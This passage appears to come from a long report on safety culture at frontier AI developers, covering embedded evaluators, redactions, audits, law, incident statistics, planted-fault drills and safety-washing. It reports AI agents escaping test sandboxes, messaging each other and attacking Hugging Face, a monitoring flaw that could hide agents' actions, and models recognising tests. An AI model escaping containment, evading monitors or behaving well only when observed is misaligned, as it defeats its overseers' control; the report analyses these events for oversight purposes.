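None of the new arrangements appears to have led to published findings by the end of November, but METR had done similar work at both companies before. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI to test its system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw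 a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

METR has twice publicly disagreed with Anthropic's own account of the risks of AI speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the part of an Anthropic risk report dealing with these risks did not adequately support its conclusion, and thought the company had relied too heavily on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the next edition, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

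METR also spent 11 weeks measuring how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its main result was that scores on a combined set of benchmarks had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down and which was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had invited METR in before either of those things happened, and it kept working with METR after the critical review in May.

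This record is modest evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticise it. But it covers only one evaluator at one company, and METR chose which disagreements to publish. Outsiders can't know how many criticisms an evaluator softened to keep its access.

### Secrecy, money and access

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a conclusion rested on something they could not see. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up in Anthropic's AI R&D would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the danger METR was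 worried about (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

McCandlish's argument is sound for details of how to train a model, but it would be much weaker for details of how a company handles its alerts, which no rival could use to build a stronger system. A company can easily blur the two, since a record of why an alert went off may describe the training method. An evaluator therefore needs the right to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as METR can at Anthropic. In the summer's pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not even disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

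INPO's inspectors see nearly everything but share almost none of it with the public. This works because the chief executives and the insurer see the ratings and the regulator can step in. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, mainly inform the public, so a company has a reason to limit what they see. Transluce's pilot combines the two approaches, because a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. That committee is part of the organisation under assessment, so an insurer or a government office would be a more independent reader.

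OpenAI's restrictions limit Apollo's evaluators most in interviews. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the evaluators can talk to. If someone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, although they can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An engineer who remembers the dismissals in October would probably not volunteer that colleagues restart halted tests without reading the alert. If one did, OpenAI would decide whether to confirm it.

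These rules have a purpose. Employees can be wrong or have a grievance, and a company should be able to correct a false claim before it spreads. A principle from September, reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, similarly gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly allow this, but they usually set a deadline. An evaluator could protect both employees and the company by interviewing people it picks at random and reporting only what several of them say independently.

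Evaluators can also be captured through money. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet it pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it benefits when Anthropic does well. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Auditors have faced the same conflict of interest. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for the audit, and the next year Enron collapsed in one of the largest accounting scandals in American history.

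Evaluators can also come to share their hosts' views without being paid by them. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. He found that examiners deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. METR is also in a weaker position than bank examiners, because a bank cannot send them home, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, although it would have to explain why to the press.

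Access does not help much if evaluators lack time to use it. METR and Redwood relied heavily on AI agents to read the records of the Hugging Face attack, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. INPO has several hundred staff for fewer than 100 reactors. Six people at Anthropic, however good, will have to choose a few practices to examine closely.

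### Auditing the culture as well as the policy

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors published in January 2026, proposes a mature system of oversight in which independent auditors would use non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security. They would also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. They would read governance records and interview staff.

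The paper explicitly includes safety culture among the slower-changing things that auditors should study in depth from time to time. Automated checks would track what changes daily, such as system settings, and a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. Culture needs in-depth study because a policy document cannot show whether people follow it. An auditor can read OpenAI's rule on when staff should pause work after a severe alert, but to find out whether they do, the auditor has to compare the times of past alerts and pauses and ask the people on call what happened.

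Brundage and his co-authors describe four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and his co-authors considered this the best assurance available when their paper appeared. At the second level, auditors have deeper access and assess the company as a whole, and METR's work at Anthropic seems to be moving towards this. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that for an AI developer.

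The paper would also protect auditors' independence with standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and with waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. OpenAI's November announcement also provides for waiting periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. To oversee the auditors, the paper proposes a body that could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one Congress created after Enron to inspect accounting firms. This is a sensible way to hold auditors accountable, but nobody has set up such a body. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits, but they also know better than almost anyone what access developers refuse to give auditors.

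### What the law requires

In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to use independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is not legally binding, though President Trump called it "morally binding". ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. On a loose reading, they may satisfy it. The companies choose the auditors and negotiate the terms, so an auditor's main way to press an objection is to make it public.

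Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that people feel able to raise concerns. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the duties in the EU's AI Act that the code helps companies meet are binding, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

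Safety climate surveys therefore have a place in European regulation, but this has drawbacks. Companies know that a poor result could count against them, and staff may guess this too. Survey scores can also rise without accidents falling, as the workplace studies showed. The code's question about whether reports made through internal channels lead to action is better, because an inspector can trace each report to a decision.

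Illinois has included outside audits of frontier developers in legislation, SB 315. An audit required by statute does not rely on the company's goodwill, and the state backs the auditor if the company refuses to cooperate. The audit's value for judging culture will depend on who pays the auditors and whether they can read internal messages and interview employees without approval. An audit limited to published policies and records the company selects could have passed OpenAI in June 2026.

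Lawsuits may reveal more about a company's practices than inspectors, auditors or rival companies can. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI disputes the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, which embedded evaluators can't do. But the lawyers will be doing this months after the harm, and their aim will be to win the case.

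No American agency licenses frontier models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, but Amodei now wants something close to that. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed a law requiring independent tests and embedded evaluators, with regulators who could block a model's release or its use inside the company. He argues that voluntary commitments are not enough, because one careless developer could endanger the public even if the others behave well. The proposal may also be self-interested, since the law would make Anthropic's rivals open up to outside evaluators as far as Anthropic has to METR. Nuclear companies would recognise that motive, and it does not make his argument wrong.

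Such a regulator would not need to understand models better than their developers do. The commission shut Peach Bottom because operators were asleep, which took no knowledge of reactor physics to recognize. A government inspector based permanently at OpenAI, with the power to halt a test, could have asked on 27 June 2026 why agents were writing to each other and kept the test stopped until someone could explain it.

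## How can a programme be judged when disasters are too rare to count?

Low injury rates can mislead inspectors as easily as managers. Federal safety inspectors visited BP's oil refinery in Texas City several times in the years before it exploded in 2005, mostly because workers had died there, but did not see that a much larger accident was likely. Their agency concentrated on sites with high injury rates, and Texas City's was very low.

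### Good injury figures at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting part of the refinery pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling while the 170-foot tower filled to the top. Liquid then shot out of a vent stack and turned to vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the stack's drum, and injured 180 other people.

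The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, found many warnings. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the tower had overfilled to some degree in most start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, had investigated these events. In July 2004, four months after a burst pipe started a fire that caused $30 million of damage, the refinery's managers told a senior BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". A fire that hurts nobody doesn't affect an injury rate, and BP's version of the rate counted a death the same as any other injury.

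At the Board's urging, BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for good process safety, which gave it a "false sense of confidence". BP had reduced everyday injuries, but most of these come from causes such as falls and vehicle accidents, and preventing them does not fix a broken gauge on a tower. The panel also warned that a long time without a major accident may make people complacent.

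In Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, an industry representative was still defending refineries after the explosion by citing their 2008 injury rate of 1.1 per 100 workers, against 5 in manufacturing as a whole. That rate doesn't measure the risk of another explosion. An AI company could make a similar mistake with figures about its chatbot, which might refuse more harmful requests every year while the company's test environments became easier for agents to escape.

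### How long would the proof take?

Counting serious incidents would avoid this mistake, but a company may have too few of them to learn much. Suppose a developer averages two a year and introduces a programme that halves that average. There is still about a 39% chance that the year after the programme will have at least as many incidents as the year before.

Statisticians plan a study by working out how much data it needs for a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting a real effect with the standard 5% significance test. The square root of a count of independent events has a standard deviation of about ½, however large the average count is. The difference between the square roots of two such counts therefore has a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71. For an 80% chance of detection, the expected difference has to be 2.8 times that standard deviation (1.96 for the significance test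 plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), or 1.98.

Over T years before the programme, the developer expects 2T incidents, and over T years after it expects T. The calculation is then:

√(2T) − √T = 0.414 × √T = 1.98

√T = 4.78, so T ≈ 23 years

The developer would need 23 years of records from before the programme and 23 from after it. Now suppose it counts a more common event, such as an agent trying to reach a blocked address, which its systems log 200 times a year. If the programme halves these too:

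√(200T) − √(100T) = 4.14 × √T = 1.98

√T = 0.478, so T ≈ 0.23 years, or about 12 weeks

In both cases the developer needs about 46 events before the programme and 23 after it, but the time needed to collect them differs. Anthropic found three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs in its records. At that rate, a company would need about 2.1 million runs before the programme and as many after it to show that it had halved the rate of break-ins. Smaller improvements take much longer to detect. If the programme cut the 200 logged events by a quarter instead of half, the company would need about 13 months of records from before the programme and another 13 from after it.

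These figures are optimistic because they assume that events happen independently and that nothing else changes. If bursts of linked events, like the attack on Hugging Face, made the variance of the counts three times their average, every period above would have to be three times as long. A developer might also run twice as many tests in the second period, so it should count events per 10,000 runs. Adjusting for a new model that is better at finding gaps is harder, which is a strong reason to compare periods over 12 weeks rather than several years.

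### When fewer reports are bad news

A company could count the near misses that staff report, but as with aviation's reporting system, the count depends on how much staff trust the process as well as on how many near misses happen. Suppose 200 near misses happen in a year and staff report 20% of them, or 40. If a good programme halves the near misses to 100 and earns enough trust that staff report 60%, reports rise to 60. If a manager punishes bad news instead, near misses might double to 400 while reporting falls to 5%. The company would then get only 20 reports and look safer, even though near misses had doubled.

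Texas City had this problem too. Some workers feared retaliation for reporting safety problems, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, and the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel thought BP's system probably missed incidents and near misses at all five refineries. A company should still collect reports, because they explain things that a log can't, but it shouldn't use the number of reports to judge its programme.

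Events that software logs automatically are better for judging a programme, since nobody has to decide to report them. Examples are attempts to reach a blocked address, or tests that ran while the monitor was off. The count can still change if engineers make the monitor more sensitive. To correct for this, the company can keep the old logs and run the new monitor on them, so that it measures both periods the same way.

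Comparing logs with reports also gives a rough estimate of how many events both miss. Suppose the logs contain 80 events, staff report 50, and 40 appear in both. Staff reported half of the logged events. If they also reported half of all events, there were 100 in total, and 10 appeared in neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous events are more likely to appear in both lists.

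### Planting faults

A company can also test its safeguards by staging harmless events instead of waiting for real disasters. Some airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags to check whether the screeners notice. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

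At an AI company, a small team of outsiders could open a network connection in a test environment that leads only to a server they control. They could also leave a dummy file that looks like model weights where too many people can read it, or post messages in shared software that seem to come from AI agents. They would then record when somebody noticed, when the warning reached a person who could halt the work, and when the work stopped. Timing these steps separately would show whether the company needs better monitors or, like OpenAI in June 2026, a better channel between teams.

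The testers decide how many faults to plant, so they can collect enough data quickly. If staff catch 60% of planted faults before a programme and 90% after it, planting about 30 faults in each period gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At two faults a week, each period takes 15 weeks.

Staff who know that testers plant faults may assume that a real alert is another drill. Testers should therefore reveal a planted fault only after staff have escalated it or a time limit has passed, and staff should have to treat every alert as real. Publishing results for teams instead of individuals would help keep the tests from feeling like traps. Planted faults can test only for hazards that somebody has thought of, so they probably can't test for surprises like the attack on Hugging Face.

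### Leading indicators

A leading indicator, such as the number of overdue repairs, is expected to change before accidents happen, while a lagging indicator, such as the number of explosions, changes afterwards. The Baker Panel told BP to track both. ISHN's *US Chemical Safety Board report marks 20th anniversary* lists standards for process safety indicators among the changes the chemical industry has since made. The American Petroleum Institute's standard, first published in 2010, has four tiers: large releases, smaller releases, occasions when a safety system had to activate, and lapses in management such as late inspections.

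An AI developer could use the same structure. A break-in at an outside company would belong in the top tier, an agent reaching the internet in the second, and an escape that the outer layer of a sandbox stopped in the third. The measures below would fit in the fourth tier.

| Indicator | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue safety fixes | Share of agreed fixes that an independent person had not confirmed as finished by the original deadline | Teams may agree only to easy fixes or set distant deadlines |
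| Exceptions granted | Approved departures from a written safety rule, per 100 decisions that the rule covers | It falls if staff stop asking for permission |
| Time from discovery to disclosure | Days from the first recorded sign of an incident to the day the company told the people affected | A company that never looks for incidents has nothing to time |
| Launches delayed or refused | Share of launch reviews in which the reviewers postponed, restricted or blocked the launch | Zero may mean safe models or timid reviewers |

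A count of overdue fixes should use the original deadlines, because managers can otherwise clear the list by moving the dates. A 2003 audit at Texas City found that safety actions stayed overdue without anyone stepping in. Its first recommendation was to end a culture that tolerated exceptions to safety rules. Time to disclosure should be measured from when any employee or monitor first records a warning sign. Measuring from when executives confirm the incident leaves out the weeks the warning took to reach them.

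A record of no delayed launches is hard to interpret, so an auditor should also read the reasons reviewers gave for approving or objecting to each launch. A developer whose teams fix problems early might rarely need a delay. But if its reviewers raised serious objections to several launches and those launches all went ahead on schedule, the reviewers probably have little power.

None of these figures helps if leaders ignore them. BP had some process safety data before the explosion, but the Baker Panel thought the company either did not understand the data or did not accept what it showed. BP also combined figures as it reported them upward, so the senior managers of its refining business no longer saw separate numbers for each refinery. An AI company's board should therefore see the worst team's figure as well as the average.

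BP's targets conflicted as well. In late 2003 the Texas City site set goals for its injury rate and for completing safety actions in general, and in 2004 it added a goal to cut maintenance spending by 25%. It did not add a goal for completing process safety actions until early 2005.

### A trial that a company could run

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its own teams would benefit from the kind of feedback to team leaders that changed supervisors' conversations in the factory Zohar and Polachek studied. It could introduce the feedback in stages. With 12 teams, three picked at random would start in the first quarter, three more in the second, and so on until all had joined. Throughout the year, outside assessors who did not know which teams had joined would plant faults in every team's work and record how quickly each team escalated them.

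Each quarter, the analysts would compare teams that had joined with teams still waiting. A new model or a frightening incident would affect both groups, so the company would be less likely to credit the programme with an improvement that was happening anyway. Without a random order, the keenest team leaders would probably go first. The random order also lets the analysts test whether luck could explain the result. A computer can recalculate the result for a large sample of the 369,600 ways to divide 12 teams evenly among the four quarters. If very few produce as large a difference as the real order did, luck is an unlikely explanation.

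This test is weak when there are few teams. If a company has four teams and adds one to the programme each quarter, there are 24 orders in which they could join, so even the strongest possible result would come up by chance about 4% of the time. With three teams there are six orders, and no result could pass the usual 5% threshold. Planting more faults in each team helps only a little, because the same engineer may catch or miss them all. Several developers could solve the shortage of teams by running the same trial together and sharing only the results.

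Spillover would be another problem, as it may have been among the English intensive care units waiting to join Matching Michigan. Engineers at an AI company share software and chat channels, and may change teams during the year. If teams waiting to start the programme copy it from others, the trial will underestimate its effect.

AI companies also reorganise often, as OpenAI did with its safety teams, and a team that joined a trial in January might not exist by June. Analysts would have to count people in their original group even after they moved, which would again make a real effect look smaller. Some programmes take months to work, so the last teams to join would need a follow-up after the final quarter.

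A company shouldn't delay a measure that already has strong support, such as disconnecting test environments from the internet, just to run a trial. Trials suit measures whose value is uncertain. Dyreborg and colleagues list several of these, including safety campaigns, safety climate programmes and audits, and ask for more research on them. A trial of feedback would show whether it makes staff notice and escalate faults faster, but not directly whether it prevents disasters. That result is useful if slow escalation contributes to disasters, as it apparently did before the attack on Hugging Face.

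### What an outside scorecard can see

Outsiders without these figures have to judge companies mainly by their disclosures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers in July on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute says it wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies.

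Seven experts read public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, then graded each area using whatever weights they thought right. The published grades are averages, and the Future of Life Institute keeps the individual ones confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether the gap between OpenAI's 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01 is larger than the disagreement among the experts. Small changes between editions are equally hard to interpret.

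Missing survey answers probably affected the lowest grades. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and Mistral said the framework did not suit its approach. A company that discloses little may also do little, and investors or governments could reasonably hold its silence against it. But readers can't tell from the grade whether a company has poor practices or poor disclosure, and ten of the 37 indicators are explicitly about sharing information.

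OpenAI's grade shows the limits of this evidence most clearly. The experts ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad set of evaluations and used varied outside testers. The institute published the index on 7 July 2026. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations the same day, and four days later its agents attacked Hugging Face from them. The experts had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. By then one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet, but nobody outside the company could have known. The index credited OpenAI for running evaluations but had no way to check whether they were sealed.

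The index is much better at detecting changes to public promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the index's finding that leading developers had weakened key commitments, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of a policy. According to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, the experts also found that none of the nine companies was running human uplift trials, which measure whether access to a model makes people better at harmful tasks.

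Some of the advice also concerned issues close to the problems that surfaced that summer. OpenAI was advised to assess the risks of using a model internally before wide internal use began, and to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers. Outsiders can spot weaknesses like these because a published policy describes who decides what, but they would need the company's records to learn how often OpenAI's leaders have overruled their advisers.

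The institute could ask for some of those records in its next survey, such as the share of safety fixes that were overdue at the end of the last quarter. An evaluator who already works inside the company could confirm the answer. The grade would then depend less on how well a company writes its policies.

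## How can safety-washing be recognised?

Safety-washing means presenting activity as safety work when it does little to reduce risk. A developer can earn a good grade for a well-written policy whether or not its staff follow it. The word is modelled on greenwashing, which means exaggerating a company's environmental efforts. The term suggests deliberate deception, but an organisation can drift into safety-washing without anybody lying, which makes it harder to recognise.

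### How official structures drift away from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977) described the mechanism in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, job titles and procedures because society sees these as marks of a properly run organisation. Whether or not these structures improve the work, they bring legitimacy, which attracts money and helps the organisation survive. They also make it harder to accuse the organisation of negligence.

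Official procedures often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep them on paper and let staff do the job differently. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. To hide the difference, managers set vague goals and avoid measuring results. A hospital, for example, can report how many patients it treated but not how many it cured. Inspections become ceremonial, because a thorough one might reveal how the work is really done. Outsiders often go along with this, since accepting a certificate is easier than checking the work.

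Meyer and Rowan thought that the people involved usually trust one another to do their jobs, and that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent". Their theory, which the paper does not test, suggests that decoupling is most likely where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces. A steel mill's customers can test the steel, but hardly anybody outside an AI developer can test whether its models are under control.

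### A programme without penalties

The American chemical industry is a rare case in which researchers could measure results. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created an industry code, Responsible Care, and required every member to join. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, notes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

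Members of Responsible Care accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, process safety and emergencies. The codes didn't specify how much pollution a company had to cut. One code required continuing reductions in waste, and a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each year companies assessed their own progress, and the chief executive signed the assessment.

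King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the programme's members with other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using a government database in which factories report their yearly emissions of toxic chemicals. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount predicted from its number of employees and line of business.

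Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly between 1990 and 1996. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about 2. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the study period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while improving more slowly than non-members.

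The evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker. When King and Lenox used a method that allows for lasting differences between companies, members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. Their models also explained little of the variation in how fast companies improved, and they measured emissions because accidents were too rare to compare. They can still say with some confidence that the programme brought its members no visible advantage.

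King and Lenox thought the lack of penalties was the main reason. The association had expelled nobody for failing to follow the codes, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies with poor records could join to escape criticism, and members could take credit for the programme without following the codes. King and Lenox call the result a smoke screen, because outsiders cannot tell careful companies from careless ones when both belong to the same programme. After an accident, a member could also cite its participation as evidence that it had not been negligent.

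The association couldn't easily have been stricter, since antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another. The nuclear industry's INPO, however, could turn to a regulator. It had twice given its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it.

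Responsible Care later gained a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to a defender quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report that credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. So a weak programme can improve once somebody publishes its results.

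The White House accord also has no legal penalties. It has only six signatories, so it should be easier to monitor than a trade association with 160, but nobody yet collects the equivalent of the emissions data. Without it, a researcher in ten years could not tell whether the signatories had done better than anyone else.

### The Nimrod's safety case

More paperwork doesn't necessarily close the gap. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed about 18 months before the crash. According to the official inquiry, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000.

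Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led that inquiry, wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His later paper, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), describes how the safety case was produced. The Ministry of Defence paid the aircraft's original manufacturers to write it. The engineers and crews who worked with the Nimrod had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. It left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It also did not mention that a compartment where fuel ran close to very hot pipes had no fire suppression system.

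Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants made them long to justify their invoices, and auditors checked that authors had followed the process but not whether the argument was sound. Worst of all, authors set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for what could make it dangerous. In an earlier speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) said that people had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown safely for 30 years.

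Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the armed forces to write their own, keep them short and give crews and maintenance staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to UK MAA's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the military aviation regulator set up after the inquiry.

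His advice applies to the safety cases that OpenAI has begun to require. The engineers who build a test environment should help write its safety case, because they know which connections tend to stay open. People from outside the team should then try to prove the case wrong. Readers can also check whether a safety case lists unsolved problems. If it lists none, and the company only partly understands the model's abilities, its writers probably weren't looking for them.

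### Safety scores that rise by themselves

AI developers often support their claims with benchmarks, standard tests that give each model a score. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) examined whether benchmarks presented as safety tests measure safety. It compared dozens of models' scores on these benchmarks with their general capability, such as broad knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores closely tracked capability and the amount of computing used in training.

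A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work and report the higher score as progress on safety. For example, a model that knows more facts will probably repeat fewer popular myths. This benefits users, but it doesn't show that the developer has become more careful, and the same model may also be better at escaping a sandbox. Ren and colleagues proposed that safety research should concentrate on goals that researchers can measurably separate from general capability.

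A developer can partly correct for this by reporting how a model scores compared with other models of similar capability. King and Lenox similarly compared each chemical plant's emissions with those expected for its size.

The models in the 2024 study are now well out of date, and individual correlations may have changed. Some of the safety results developers have published since then don't improve automatically with capability. For example, Anthropic reported how often Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed internal safety tests. Models may now recognise when they are being tested, so a good score could mean only that a model behaves well when it knows it is in a test. OpenAI's proposal to block training runs in which models recognise tests too often would deal with part of that problem.

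### Who gains from the warnings?

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought they wanted to win over investors before selling shares to the public, and to prepare for a change in political mood after the midterm elections. If investors and suppliers come to see the largest companies as the safest, smaller competitors will find it harder to grow.

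Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that warnings about threats to humanity's existence drew attention away from present dangers such as AI in weapons. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government agency that tests AI models, pointed out that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency and instead wanted to choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for Transluce, one of the evaluators that OpenAI later chose, so his employer could benefit from the arrangement he criticised.

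Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. OpenAI's answer is stronger because a pause delays products, whereas calling for a law requires almost no sacrifice until one is written. But OpenAI paused after its agents had escaped, so outsiders can learn little from the pause about what it would have done without that embarrassment.

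The laws a company proposes are better evidence of its intentions than its calls for regulation. In autumn 2026 critics learned that Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill. According to Wiblin's summary, only the Commerce Secretary could request a halt to a dangerous training run, and only from a single court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The bill would also have overridden most of the AI laws passed by California, Illinois and New York.

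Wiblin found this hard to reconcile with the 25% chance that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives of AI going "really, really badly". He could see why Anthropic might not trust the Trump administration with wide powers, since some officials have been very hostile to the company. But he thought the bill could have reduced that danger by letting state attorneys general go to the court too. Anthropic defended the bill at length and said it would rewrite the part about the states. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, but described the problem as one of communication. His November proposal to let regulators block a model's release would constrain Anthropic much more.

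A company can fear its technology and also profit from saying so, and outsiders can rarely separate the two motives. But they can check whether the bad news a company shares also promotes its product. A warning that AI may become dangerously powerful can lead investors to think the company's product is powerful. Anthropic's admission in September that it had made overly strong claims about why Claude broke into other companies' systems has no such benefit, so it is better evidence of honesty.

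### Five tests

Since motives are so hard to establish, it is more useful to test the measures themselves. The cases above suggest five questions.

A safety measure is better evidence of real commitment if it burdens the company, especially if it would burden a careless company more than a careful one. For example, letting an outsider read the records of past alerts poses little risk to a developer that handled them well but would expose one that didn't.

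Does it bind the company in advance? Responsible Care let each company choose its own targets, so almost any result could count as success.

One sign of safety-washing is a safety review that careless companies can easily pass. If every company passes, the result doesn't help outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If careful companies pass 95% of the time and careless ones 90%, a pass lowers the chance that the company is careless only from 50% to 49%. If careless companies pass just 30% of the time, a pass lowers it to 24%.

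Do outsiders check the measure, and do they know enough to do so? Has it ever changed a decision, for instance by delaying a launch or stopping a test? The last question is probably the best, but also the hardest for outsiders to answer. The table applies all five questions to seven measures.

| Measure | Costs something? | Binds in advance? | Can produce bad news? | Checked by outsiders? | Has changed a decision? |
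|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual awareness training | A little staff time | No | Only if someone tests staff afterwards | Rarely | No known case |
| Safety climate survey | Very little | No | Yes, if staff answer freely | Rarely | Only if managers act on it |
| Safety benchmark score | Little | Only if a release depends on it | Less likely if the score rises with capability | Yes, if others can run the test | Depends on the company's release rules |
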